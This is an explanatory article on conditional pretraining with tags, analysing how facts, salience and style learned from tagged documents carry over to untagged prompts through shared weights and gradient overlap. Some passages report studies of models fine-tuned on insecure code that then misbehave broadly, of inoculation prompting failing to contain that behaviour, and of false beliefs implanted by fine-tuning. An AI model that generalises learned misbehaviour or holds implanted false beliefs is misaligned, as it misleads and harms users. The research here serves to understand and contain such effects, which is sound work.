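# Why language models can use knowledge from tagged documents when the tag is absent

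## Tagged pretraining and what it means for knowledge to cross the tag

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making a large language model. Developers collect a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and train the model to predict it. Some of this text is material they don't want the model to reproduce, such as insults, private addresses, sloppy code, and instructions for dangerous work. They can delete these documents, or they can keep them and put a *tag*, which is a special token or short string, in front of each one. They then train one model on all the documents to predict each one given its tag or the absence of one. This is called *conditional pretraining*. When developers use it on unwanted text, they hope the model will learn from the tagged documents but use what it learned only when the tag is present.

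A language model can often use facts and skills in an *untagged context* even when they appeared only in tagged documents during training. An untagged context is any prompt or document without the tag, such as an ordinary question from a user. This is useful to a developer who tagged badly written pages in order to keep their content, but it is a problem for one who tagged instructions for making a toxin. In some cases the model can use the knowledge only when the tag is present, and this needs explaining just as much.

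Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace tagged pretraining through CTRL, a 2019 model that learned "control codes" for where a text came from, such as its web address or its section of Reddit. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, later applied the technique to text that people object to and reduced offensive output by up to an order of magnitude.

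Suppose a training corpus mentions Agnes Tilbrook, an invented bridge engineer born in Tromsø. Only twenty posts on a quarrelsome forum give her birthplace, and a toxicity classifier flags all twenty, so they all carry a tag. A few untagged news stories mention Tilbrook and her bridges, but not where she comes from. Later a user asks, with no tag in the prompt, "Where was Agnes Tilbrook born?" Because Tilbrook is invented, the model cannot have learned the answer elsewhere, so if it answers such questions correctly more often than chance, it learned the answers from the tagged posts. In a real corpus, however, a fact that developers believe appears only in tagged documents may also appear in an untagged document that the classifier missed.

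### How a model learns from a document

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this using its *parameters*, also called weights, which are a fixed set of numbers. The small models of Korbak and colleagues have 124 million parameters, and large models have many billions. Everything the model has learned is in its parameters, and it has no separate store of documents to look things up in.

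A language model first looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of learned parameters that represents the token in the rest of the calculation. A special token used as a tag gets its own embedding. In GPT-2 small, the design that Korbak and colleagues used, each embedding has 768 numbers, so a new tag adds 768 parameters to a model of 124 million. The model uses all its other parameters for both tagged and untagged text, which is called *weight sharing*. A tag made of ordinary words, such as a web address, adds no parameters.

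Adding a tag to an already pretrained model is a little awkward because the tag's embedding is untrained. When Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, they started each new tag's embedding at the average of the existing embeddings, plus a little random noise. Performance still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning.

Learning happens through many small corrections. Suppose that the training text reads "Agnes Tilbrook was born in Tromsø", that the model has reached the word "in", and that it gives "Tromsø" (taken here as one token) a probability of 0.02. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 3.9. The program then works out the *gradient*, which tells it, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A *gradient step* moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

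θ(new) = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. After one step, the model might give "Tromsø" a probability of 0.03, for a loss of 3.5. In practice each step averages over many passages, and training continues through the whole corpus, which was 3.32 billion tokens even in the small runs by Korbak and colleagues. The steps adjust parameters that thousands of other sentences also depend on, rather than storing the sentence itself.

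### What the tag adds

Developers can tag a corpus with a classifier or with metadata they already have. Korbak and colleagues ran a toxic-comment classifier over every sentence and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, depending on whether its score cleared a threshold. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain above its text.

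Training then proceeds as before, except that the tag now sits in the context of every prediction. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T and tag c, the loss is

L = − Σ log p(x_t | c, x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T

and what the model learns, to the extent that it succeeds, is p(text | tag): how likely a text is, given its mark.

Tagging keeps flagged text in training, so the text still changes the model's parameters, and the tag only marks the context in which it does so. Deleted text contributes no loss and therefore no gradient. Developers can delete whole documents or single tokens. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist that removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, while Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens of medical text.

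The formula has no term for predicting the tag itself, and developers differ on whether to count the tag in the loss. Korbak and colleagues did, so their models also learned how often each tag occurs and could generate tags themselves. For some tasks, the experimenters had to set the probability of both tag tokens to zero when generating text. Gao and colleagues counted only the document, because early trials showed that training on the web address slightly hurt later performance. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose developers put a line of metadata (content type, language, domain, source) before each training example. They counted this line in the loss for about 3.8 trillion tokens, then stopped counting it. They guessed that the model had by then learned to use the line and that further training should focus on the text.

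Whether the loss includes the tag can affect how firmly a model takes up knowledge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned an already trained model on invented documents preceded by a tag, to make it believe something false. The model believed the false claim less firmly when the tag was included in the loss than when it was left out of the loss.

Masking the tag, or leaving it out of the loss, means only that the model isn't trained to predict it. The model still reads the tag when predicting the document, and every gradient step still updates the tag's embedding. The predictions can therefore come to depend on the tag to whatever extent this lowers the loss.

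### What a missing tag means

A user's question arrives without a tag, and what that absence signifies depends on how the developers handled untagged text in training.

Under one scheme, a missing tag is itself a label meaning "not flagged". *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, inserted a warning token at random positions in every segment scored as unsafe and never in safe text. The number of inserted tokens was 5% of the segment's length.

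Under the other scheme, developers randomly drop some tags, so that a missing tag means "any document". *GEPARD* (2026), a text-to-speech model, is trained with a blank in place of its conditioning prefix in 15% of samples, so that it can also run without a condition. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged. They conjecture that untagged text would otherwise be unfamiliar to the model, and they found that leaving these sentences untagged slightly improved its general ability while barely worsening its behaviour. Nearly all their text carried a "good" or "bad" tag, so prompting their model without a tag differs from prompting it with the "good" tag.

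Gao and colleagues trained four models of 1.6 billion parameters and tested them on ten standard tasks with no web address in the prompt. The model trained without addresses averaged 55.7%, while the one trained with an address on every document averaged 50.3%. Mixing in 10% untagged text throughout training raised the average to 56.4%, and saving that 10% for the end raised it to 56.7%. Each result comes from a single run, and the difference between the last two is too small to mean much, but the always-tagged model's deficit of more than five points is unlikely to be chance. A model can have a good deal of knowledge and still perform poorly when the prompt lacks something that was always present in training.

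A formula from Castillo and colleagues makes the difference between the schemes exact. They imagine a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit and a model that gets no label. To predict the next token, such a model has to guess the source from the context and blend accordingly. With "flagged" and "unflagged" in place of the two websites:

p(next | context) = p(next | context, flagged) · p(flagged | context) + p(next | context, unflagged) · p(unflagged | context)

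If the developers drop tags at random, the model should produce this blend when the tag is missing. Suppose "Tromsø" has probability 0.9 in flagged text and 0.1 in unflagged text. The blend is 0.18 if the context gives flagged text a probability of 0.1, and 0.74 if the context gives it a probability of 0.8. In Tilbrook's case the evidence is mixed. The user's question is polite, which makes the forum a less likely source, but it is about something only the forum discussed, which makes the forum more likely.

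If a missing tag means "not flagged", the model doesn't have to guess whether the text is flagged. Only the second term remains, and the model should answer in line with unflagged text. But no unflagged text gives Tilbrook's birthplace, so the training objective never rewards "Tromsø" in an untagged context, and never directly penalises it after that question either. The model has to extrapolate, which is why a correct answer under this scheme needs explaining.

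Tags may also weaken a model's ability to guess a text's source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments on artificial languages in which models trained with metadata were worse than ordinary models at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but caught up when prompts were longer. This could matter in practice because users' questions are usually short. It is unclear how far the finding carries over to web text, but it is a reason not to assume that a model trained on tags will manage the blend as well as the formula allows.

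Random dropping also makes it harder to measure *transfer*, the gain in untagged contexts that training on tagged documents causes. If each of the twenty posts about Tilbrook loses its tag with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one of them appears untagged is about 18%. At 15% it is about 96%, so the model has almost certainly seen "Tromsø" in an untagged post, and a correct answer is not evidence that knowledge crossed the tag. A clean test has to keep the tag on every document that contains a test fact.

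Developers can also use training examples to teach a model what a missing tag means. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to believe any fact placed inside a tag in its prompt and to behave as before otherwise. They trained it on documents that followed such tags, with the tag masked. They also trained it on ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag, or an irrelevant fact in the tag, each paired with the original model's answer. This was meant to produce *gating* (some authors call it conditionalization), in which the model learns to make a behaviour or an answer depend on the tag being there.

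### Availability, salience and style

"The model learned it from the tagged documents" can mean several things, and they do not have to arrive together.

The *availability* of a fact is whether the model answers correctly when asked about it without the tag. For example, a user asks where the engineer Agnes Tilbrook was born, and the model replies "Tromsø". *Salience* is how readily the model brings the fact up when nobody asked. For example, a user wants ideas for a holiday in northern Norway, and the reply mentions that Tilbrook was born in Tromsø. The *style* of the tagged documents is the forum's abusive manner, which has crossed the tag if the model calls the user an idiot for asking.

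Knowledge can become available without other changes in the model's behavior. For example, the model politely answers "Tromsø" but never mentions Tilbrook in any other conversation. This is the ideal result for a developer who tagged bad writing to keep its content.

Knowledge can be salient without being available. Suppose the forum posts always put the town first, as in "Tromsø's own Agnes Tilbrook". A model that has learned to continue "Tromsø's own" with her name may produce it whenever the town comes up. But if asked which town Tilbrook is from, it may still guess wrong, because no post required it to predict the town from her name. Style requires neither salience nor availability. A model can pick up the forum's rudeness from thousands of tagged posts and insult a user who asks for a bread recipe, without knowing who Tilbrook is.

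Experiments support distinguishing the availability of knowledge from its salience. In one case, Slocum and colleagues implanted a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, in which its trials were highly successful and the vote for its approval was unanimous. With the simplest version of their training, models mentioned the implanted subject far too often. For example, when asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, a model might bring up ALS treatments like Relyvrio. Mixing in an equal quantity of ordinary web text reduced this. Putting a masked tag before each invented document reduced it further, and the models still believed the false claim about as firmly as before. The tag therefore prevented most of the salience but left the implanted knowledge available.

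The salience score counted any mention of the drug or the vote, whether the model gave the false version or the true one, so a model could score high on salience and still get the implanted fact wrong.

The result does not apply directly to pretraining. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chat model, usually on one false claim at a time, with 40,000 invented documents about each. That is far more repetition than a fact gets from appearing in twenty forum posts. Even with the tag, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

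### The transfer ratio

To compare cases it helps to have a number for how much crosses. The *transfer ratio* is the gain in an untagged context divided by the gain in a tagged one, from the same training:

transfer ratio = (untagged accuracy after − untagged accuracy before) ÷ (tagged accuracy after − tagged accuracy before)

The best baseline is a second model trained the same way but without the tagged documents. Otherwise, the ratio also counts what the model would have learned without them.

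Suppose a test asks for the birthplaces of 500 invented people like Tilbrook, with five towns to choose from for each person, and the birthplaces appear only in tagged documents. A model that knows none of them gets 20% right by guessing, with or without the tag. After training on the tagged documents, it gets 80% right when the tag precedes the question and 65% right when it does not. These are gains of 60 and 45 points, so the ratio of the untagged gain to the tagged gain is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. A ratio of 0 would mean that the model can use the knowledge only when the tag is present, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the tag makes no difference. Researchers who study transfer across languages use a similar fraction to measure how much of what a model learns in one language it can use in another.

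The 0.75 could mean that three quarters of the birthplaces crossed the tag intact and the rest not at all, or that all of them crossed in a weakened form, so that the model sometimes guesses wrong. Scoring each question separately, over several wordings, would help to distinguish these cases.

The ratio is also unreliable when the gains are small. A rise from 20% to 24% with the tag and from 20% to 23% without it gives 0.75 again, but on 500 questions chance moves a score by about two points. Any report of the ratio should therefore include both gains.

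We can calculate the same ratio for salience and style by using a rate instead of accuracy. Suppose 1% of the model's replies are abusive before training, and after training 41% are abusive with the tag and 3% without it. The ratio for style is then 2 ÷ 40, or 0.05, compared with 0.75 for birthplaces in the same model.

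## The argument from shared weights, premise by premise

Weight sharing is the simplest explanation of why a model might answer an untagged question about Agnes Tilbrook's birthplace when only tagged posts mention it. A change that training makes to the weights for tagged text should also affect untagged text. That is too quick as it stands, because a model with shared weights can still behave quite differently with a tag and without one. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

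1. The tag cannot carry the fact, so the model has to store the fact in its weights.
2. The training loss does not fix what the model answers without the tag, because the question never comes up in untagged text.
3. The untagged answer therefore depends on how tagged documents move the weights, and a gradient step on a tagged document changes the untagged answer in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients.
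4. The two gradients overlap heavily.

If the premises hold, much of what a model learns from tagged documents should be available without the tag. Only the premise about overlap is an empirical claim about real networks. The others follow from probability theory and calculus, under conditions a developer can mostly check.

### The tag is worth only a few bits

If the logarithm in the loss is to base 2, the loss is in bits, which makes it easy to compare how much a tag lowers the loss with how much an unknown fact adds to it. Suppose the forum posts also give Tilbrook's date of birth, and a model can narrow it only to a certain hundred years, or about 36,500 days. If the model gives each day the same probability, its loss on the correct date is log₂ 36,500, or 15.2 bits.

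Now suppose that developers tag 5% of the documents in a corpus. Write p(x) for the probability of a document x in the whole corpus, and p(x | tag) for its probability among tagged documents. Since tagged documents make up 5% of the corpus, p(x) is at least 0.05 · p(x | tag). Taking logarithms gives

log₂ p(x | tag) − log₂ p(x) ≤ log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits

The left side is what a perfect predictor saves on a document by knowing that it carries the tag. The saving is at most 4.3 bits in total, however long the document is, and it reaches that limit when the text alone makes clear which kind of document it is. *Conditional Language Learning with Context* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) starts from this case, where the inequality becomes the equation p(x) = p(x | c) · p(c) for a property c that a reader could infer from the text with certainty.

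The model therefore can't get the date from the tag. In a context where 5% of documents are flagged, knowing that this one is flagged can multiply the probability of the right day by at most 20, from 1 in 36,500 to 1 in 1,825. The model's loss on the date would still be at least 10.8 bits. If it gives the date with near certainty after the tag, the rest of the information has to come from what it learned about Tilbrook.

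The tag's embedding is also made of learned parameters, so it could in principle store facts. In GPT-2 small it has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each could encode about 800 birth dates. But the rest of the network would still have to find and decode the right date for each name, and training seems unlikely to produce that arrangement when millions of other parameters are available.

Zhang, Li and Wu also tested what happens to information that a context *can* supply. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an openly available language model, on medical textbooks, and put a sentence before each document saying that it came from a medical textbook. They masked this sentence in the loss and left it out at test time. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model expect medical topics everywhere, and it became worse at predicting the first few words of general web pages. Adding the sentence during training almost eliminated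 these side effects. Beyond about the hundredth token of the textbook passages, the loss fell as far as it did in ordinary fine-tuning.

The model also kept the knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about 13 textbooks, the version with 7 billion parameters scored 53.5% before fine-tuning, 60.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 60.5% after fine-tuning with the sentence, although the sentence did not appear in the test. Replacing the sentence with a random string of letters and digits gave 60.1%, and during training the model had learned to treat even this string as a sign of medical text. So the context supplied the topic during training, and the facts went into the weights in a form that the model could use without the context. But the fine-tuning corpus was small, and Llama 2 had certainly read untagged medical text before, so the test is weaker evidence than one with invented facts would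 be.

### The loss leaves the untagged answer open

Storing a fact in the weights doesn't settle whether the model can use it without the tag. One model might complete "Agnes Tilbrook was born in" with "Tromsø" in any context, while another does so only after the tag and otherwise guesses some Norwegian town. If her birthplace appears only in tagged posts, both models have the same loss on every document in the corpus, and more posts of the same kind would not favour either of them.

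Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, make a similar point about *inoculation prompting*. In this fine-tuning method, developers take training examples that show an unwanted behaviour and add an instruction asking for it, hoping that the model won't show the behaviour when nobody asks. They argue that if every example carries the same instruction, the data don't determine when the model should show what it has learned. They report that the unwanted trait appears under prompts that don't request it, and that the wanted trait weakens under ordinary prompts.

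The premise fails if developers drop some tags at random. The best prediction without a tag is then a weighted average of the predictions for flagged and unflagged documents, and the inequality for p(x) gives its lower bound. If 5% of documents in a context are flagged, a model that is nearly certain of Tilbrook's birth date after the tag must give that date a probability of at least about 5% without the tag, which is about 1,800 times better than chance. This lower bound doesn't apply when a missing tag means "not flagged".

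Two kinds of conditional model fit the training data equally well. The first learns p(text | tag) and p(text | no tag) as separate distributions, so nothing in one affects the other. A large network has room for this, and one might call it the ideal conditional model. The second learns that tagged and untagged documents describe the same world and mostly agree where they cover the same things. It would predict that an untagged article about Tilbrook's childhood, if one existed, would mention Tromsø. By that standard the first model extrapolates badly, so the training data don't establish it as the ideal. Which one a developer gets therefore depends on the path that training takes.

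### One gradient step, two answers

Let g(tagged) be the gradient of the loss on "Tromsø" when the tag precedes the sentence, and let g(untagged) be the gradient of the loss on the same word in reply to an untagged question. No training example produces g(untagged), but an experimenter can calculate it to find out how the parameters would have to move to improve the untagged answer.

A gradient step on the tagged document moves the parameters by −η · g(tagged), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the change in the untagged loss is the untagged gradient times this movement:

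change in untagged loss ≈ −η · [g(untagged) · g(tagged)]

The dot between the gradients stands for their *inner product*, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, with one entry for each parameter. If the gradients mostly point the same way, the inner product is positive and the step on the tagged post also improves the untagged answer. If the inner product is zero, the untagged answer does not change, however much the model has learned about the post. If it is negative, the untagged answer gets worse.

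The same calculation for the tagged answer gives a change of −η · |g(tagged)|², where |g(tagged)|² is the gradient's inner product with itself. Dividing one change by the other cancels the learning rate and leaves a first-order estimate of the transfer ratio:

transfer ratio ≈ g(untagged) · g(tagged) / |g(tagged)|²

This compares decreases in loss, whereas the birthplace test compared gains in accuracy, so the two figures will not match exactly, but they should usually rise and fall together.

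In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived the formula for any pair of training and test examples and used it to trace predictions back to the training data. They multiply the inner product by the learning rate at each step in which the model trained on an example, then add up the results. They call an example with a positive total a proponent of the prediction and one with a negative total an opponent. To check the approximation, they trained a network with 240,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images. The correlation was 0.978.

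Language models are hundreds to many thousands of times larger than this, and the approximation holds only while each step is small. Garima and colleagues also point out that the formula has to change for other optimisers, such as Adam, the usual choice for training language models. Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the inner product must apply the same rescaling. The argument stays the same, although the ratio can change.

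The inner product is also central to the theory of the *neural tangent kernel*. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) uses the gradient of a network's output instead of its loss. The kernel for two inputs is the inner product of their output gradients, and it determines how much training on one input changes the output for the other. For a single output, the transfer ratio is therefore the kernel between the untagged and tagged prompts, divided by the kernel of the tagged prompt with itself. *Neural Tangent Kernel* proves that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, so in that limit the overlap at the start applies throughout training.

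Real networks have layers of finite width, and their kernels change as they learn. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) describes such a network as approximately linear near its current parameters, with a new kernel at every step. Even in fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already works well, the kernel does not always stay nearly constant. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can keep it nearly constant by penalising movement away from the pretrained parameters.

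The formula for a single small training step therefore holds even though large models are not linear. But the overlap can change during training, so measuring it once early in pretraining can't predict how much knowledge will have transferred from tagged to untagged text by the end. The overlap may shrink as the model gets better at telling the two apart.

*Influence functions* answer a slightly different question, namely how the finished model would differ if one training example had counted a little more. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) credits the idea to work in statistics from 1974 onwards and to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. For a tagged document and an untagged question, the change in the untagged loss per unit of extra weight is

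− g(untagged) · H⁻¹ · g(tagged)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse shrinks movements that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus and enlarges those that the rest of the corpus hardly cares about. Without H⁻¹, only the inner product of the gradients remains. The extra term matters here because other documents can resist a change that a tagged post pushes for.

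Influence functions assume a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies them to grammar learning, notes that for neural networks they approximate a different quantity, roughly how the model would respond if it had to stay close to its present predictions. Garima and colleagues point out that if several training examples contain the same information, removing one may change nothing, even though together they taught the model the answer. Each of the twenty posts about Tilbrook, for example, could have close to zero influence on the model's answer about her birthplace, and a developer who looked at them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

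### A model with two parameters

A very small model makes the roles of these quantities easier to see. Its output is a single number:

output = a + γ · b · t

Here t is 1 when the tag is present and 0 when it is absent. The parameter a acts in every context, and b only with the tag. The fixed number γ sets how strongly the tag switches b on. An output of 1 stands for "Tromsø", and 0 for no knowledge of the answer. The model starts from a = b = 0 and trains only on tagged examples, with a target of 1 and squared-error loss.

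Any pair of values with a + γb = 1 fits these examples perfectly. With a = 1 and b = 0, the model knows the answer in every context. With a = 0 and b = 1/γ, it knows the answer only when the tag is there. The loss is zero either way, but gradient descent leads to one particular pair. A unit of a raises the tagged output by 1 and a unit of b raises it by γ, so every step moves b by γ times as much as it moves a. Since both started at zero, b always equals γa. Training stops when a + γ²a = 1, which means

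a = 1/(1 + γ²)

Without the tag, the output is simply a.

| γ | Tagged answer | Part of it that needs the tag (γb) | Untagged answer (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The gradient formula gives the same values. The gradient of the output with respect to (a, b) is (1, γ) with the tag and (1, 0) without it. Their inner product is 1 and the squared length of the tagged gradient is 1 + γ², so the transfer ratio after the first step is 1/(1 + γ²). Because this model is linear, the ratio is the same at the end of training. It is 0.8 when γ = 0.5 and 0.1 when γ = 3, even though both parameters belong to the same model in each case.

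Adding untagged examples with a target of 0 makes the right answer depend on the tag. The error on these examples pushes a down, which leaves the tagged output below 1, so training on the tagged examples raises b. The only pair with no error in either context is a = 0 and b = 1/γ, and training ends there whatever the value of γ. The untagged output is then 0, so the model has learned gating. If the untagged examples had a target of 1 instead, a would rise to 1 and b would fall to 0.

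A tag with a weak effect lets most of the knowledge carry over to untagged text, and the model also takes longer to learn to gate on it. If contradicting examples are a small share of the mix, a shrinks at a rate proportional to γ²/(1 + γ²), which is 0.2 for γ = 0.5 and 0.9 for γ = 3.

For a language model, the contradicting examples are untagged text that conflicts with what the model learned from the tagged documents. There may be none about Tilbrook's birthplace, but there are millions that contradict the forum's rudeness, since nearly every polite page is an untagged example of writing without insults. The two-parameter model therefore suggests that style should be limited to tagged contexts more often than facts are, as in the invented case where the ratio was 0.05 for abuse and 0.75 for birthplaces. Developers can also add contradicting examples on purpose, as Sutradhar and Roger did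 when they paired untagged instructions with the original model's answers.

Contradictions on one subject might reduce transfer on another. Suppose the model has many separate items to learn, each with its own a and b, but all sharing a single γ, which training can now adjust. Suppose also that 100 of the items are habits of style that untagged text contradicts. If γ starts at 0.5, it ends at about 3.2, because raising it helps with all 100 habits. If the model then learns a fact from tagged documents alone while γ stays at that value, the fact has a transfer ratio of about 0.09, compared with 0.8 if γ had stayed at 0.5.

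Experiments are needed to show whether large models learn a general switch of this kind. If they do, the premise that the loss doesn't determine the untagged answer is weaker, because training on untagged text that never mentions Tilbrook could still affect the model's answers about her. It could teach the model that what it learns from tagged documents doesn't apply elsewhere.

### Whether the gradients overlap

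There are decent reasons to expect a large overlap. A tag adds very few parameters of its own, and the words after it are the same with or without it. If the model processes "Agnes Tilbrook was born in" in roughly the same way with and without the tag, the two gradients will fall on roughly the same parameters with the same signs. This corresponds to a small γ in the two-parameter model.

Sharing parameters doesn't guarantee this. The gradient for a weight depends on how active the neurons on either side of it are, and a tag can change that activity. If a neuron is active only after the tag, its outgoing weights get a gradient from tagged text and none from the untagged question, just as b does. Two directions picked at random in a space with one dimension for each of millions of parameters are almost exactly perpendicular, so overlap has to come from the way the network has learned to process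 text.

Knowledge can fail to transfer even when weights are shared. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found essentially no transfer of facts between two copies of English that had separate word embeddings but shared the layers in between. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, used a similar construction to show that a shared solution exists but that training from an ordinary start does not find it. Transfer can also fail within a single vocabulary. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, reports that the influence of a training text drops to nearly zero when its key phrases come in the opposite order. A post that begins "Tromsø's own Agnes Tilbrook" might therefore do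 almost nothing to help a model answer a question that gives her name and asks for the town, with or without a tag.

There is also some evidence on the other side, most of it indirect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. They found that fine-tuning shifted the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and that the shifts on training prompts had a moderate to high overlap with those on quite different evaluation prompts. Activation shifts are not gradients, and the study wasn't about tags, but the result fits the idea that a change made for one kind of prompt tends to move the model in a similar direction on others.

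Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, estimated the transfer ratio for the strength of a trait, which they call k, with the training prompt acting as the tag. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on about 1,700 replies that each showed two traits, such as playfulness and brevity. During training, each request asked for one particular trait by name. They then rated the model on eight traits, with and without that request. Across 32 combinations, k was consistently close to 1, and a little lower where the effect was large.

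That is about as much transfer as a proponent of the argument could hope for, but the conditions were favourable. The training prompt was an ordinary phrase the model already understood, the training run was short, and no examples without the request contradicted the ones with it. The traits were also general habits, so the result is weak evidence about whether specific facts, such as birthplaces, transfer.

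Wichers and colleagues use k to explain why an instruction can hold back a behaviour even when the ratio is near 1. In their account, the gain under a neutral prompt is k times the difference between the level of the trait in the training data and the level that the instruction already produces. If asking for a brief reply already makes the model brief, it has little left to learn about brevity, so little carries over to the neutral prompt. In the playful and brief case, asking for brevity kept brevity out of the model's ordinary replies and left it almost as playful as normal training did. In another case, they asked for playfulness while training on replies that were playful and empathetic, and the model failed to pick up the empathy too. Playful replies tend to be empathetic anyway, so the request had already produced much of the empathy.

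This agrees with the count in bits. A tag or instruction can help the model predict tone and topic, and the gradient for those shrinks as the model learns what the tag goes with. But a tag that appears on 5% of documents can't predict "Tromsø", so almost all of the loss on that fact remains and produces a gradient that changes the weights. How much that change affects the answer to the untagged question still depends on the overlap, so the claim about overlap needs testing separately for facts, skills and habits.

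### When the question suggests the missing tag

An untagged question can resemble the tagged documents so closely that the model treats it much as if the tag were there. A question about something that only the forum discussed is a likely example. In the two-parameter model, t would then be something like 0.4 instead of 0. With γ = 3, the parameter that acts everywhere contributes 0.1 to the answer and the parameter that depends on the tag contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, for an output of 0.46. A tester would conclude that nearly half the knowledge had carried over to untagged questions, when most of it still depends on the tag and the question's resemblance to the tagged documents has partly substituted for the tag.

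The gradient formula also gives 0.46, because the untagged question now has a gradient for b as well. This counts as overlap, but it depends on the prompt's wording and subject, so a different question might not have it.

Several fine-tuning studies have found behaviour of this kind. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which is not the paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, models learned to write insecure code under an instruction that asked for bad behaviour. A later prompt saying that the model writes *secure* code could still bring out broad misbehaviour, perhaps because it was on the same subject. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine harmful behaviour to prompts containing a newly invented token. Prompts that only hinted at the same setting increased the behaviour even without the token, and prompts that negated the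 instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms often did too. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the activations a prompt produces with those from the original training prompt. The more similar the activations were, the more strongly the suppressed behaviour returned, and this similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording or meaning. The result covers two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5, and it is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

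An experimenter can try to separate the two routes by asking for the same fact in many ways, some close to the forum's style and some far from it. If the knowledge is in parameters that act on every input, the model should still recall the fact when the wording changes, but if the knowledge is gated by the tag, recall should get worse as the questions sound less like the forum. The subject is harder to vary, since only the forum discussed Tilbrook's birthplace. Adding plenty of untagged text about her and the other invented people that doesn't mention where they were born would at least keep their names from being a cue for the forum.

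## How a transformer retrieves a fact and where a tag can act

The gradients for a tagged post and an untagged question overlap if the network processes Agnes Tilbrook's name similarly in both. Researchers have traced how language models recall facts about named people and things, mostly by disabling or replacing one part of the computation at a time and measuring how the answer changes. They used ordinary prompts without tags, but their results narrow down where a tag could act.

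Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer has a list of numbers, or *state*, for each token in the text. The state begins as the token's embedding and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds two things to it:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

*Attention* adds information from earlier tokens to a token's state. The model computes a *query* from that state and compares it with the state of each earlier token. The better the match, the more that earlier token contributes. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token's state at a time. The model predicts the next word from the final state of the last token. In "Agnes Tilbrook was born in", the state of the last token, "in", starts out the same whoever the sentence is about, so any information about Tilbrook has to reach it through attention.

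### How GPT-2 recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the states that carry a fact in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every state. They ran each prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single state from the clean run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered.

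Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring only an MLP's output recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention's output recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

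They tested this by editing the model. An MLP has two matrices, and they treated the second as a lookup table. The *key* is the activations that the name produces inside the MLP, and the *value* is what the layer adds to the name's state. They changed this matrix in a single layer so that one name's key returned a value leading to a false answer. Across 7,500 such edits, the model preferred the new answer every time with the original prompt and 96.4% of the time with a reworded one. Its score on related subjects, which the edit should not have affected, fell from 78.1% to 75.4%.

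The edits show that one layer can hold a fact that the model still recalls when the prompt is reworded. They are weaker evidence about where ordinary training puts facts, because later work found that edits can also succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

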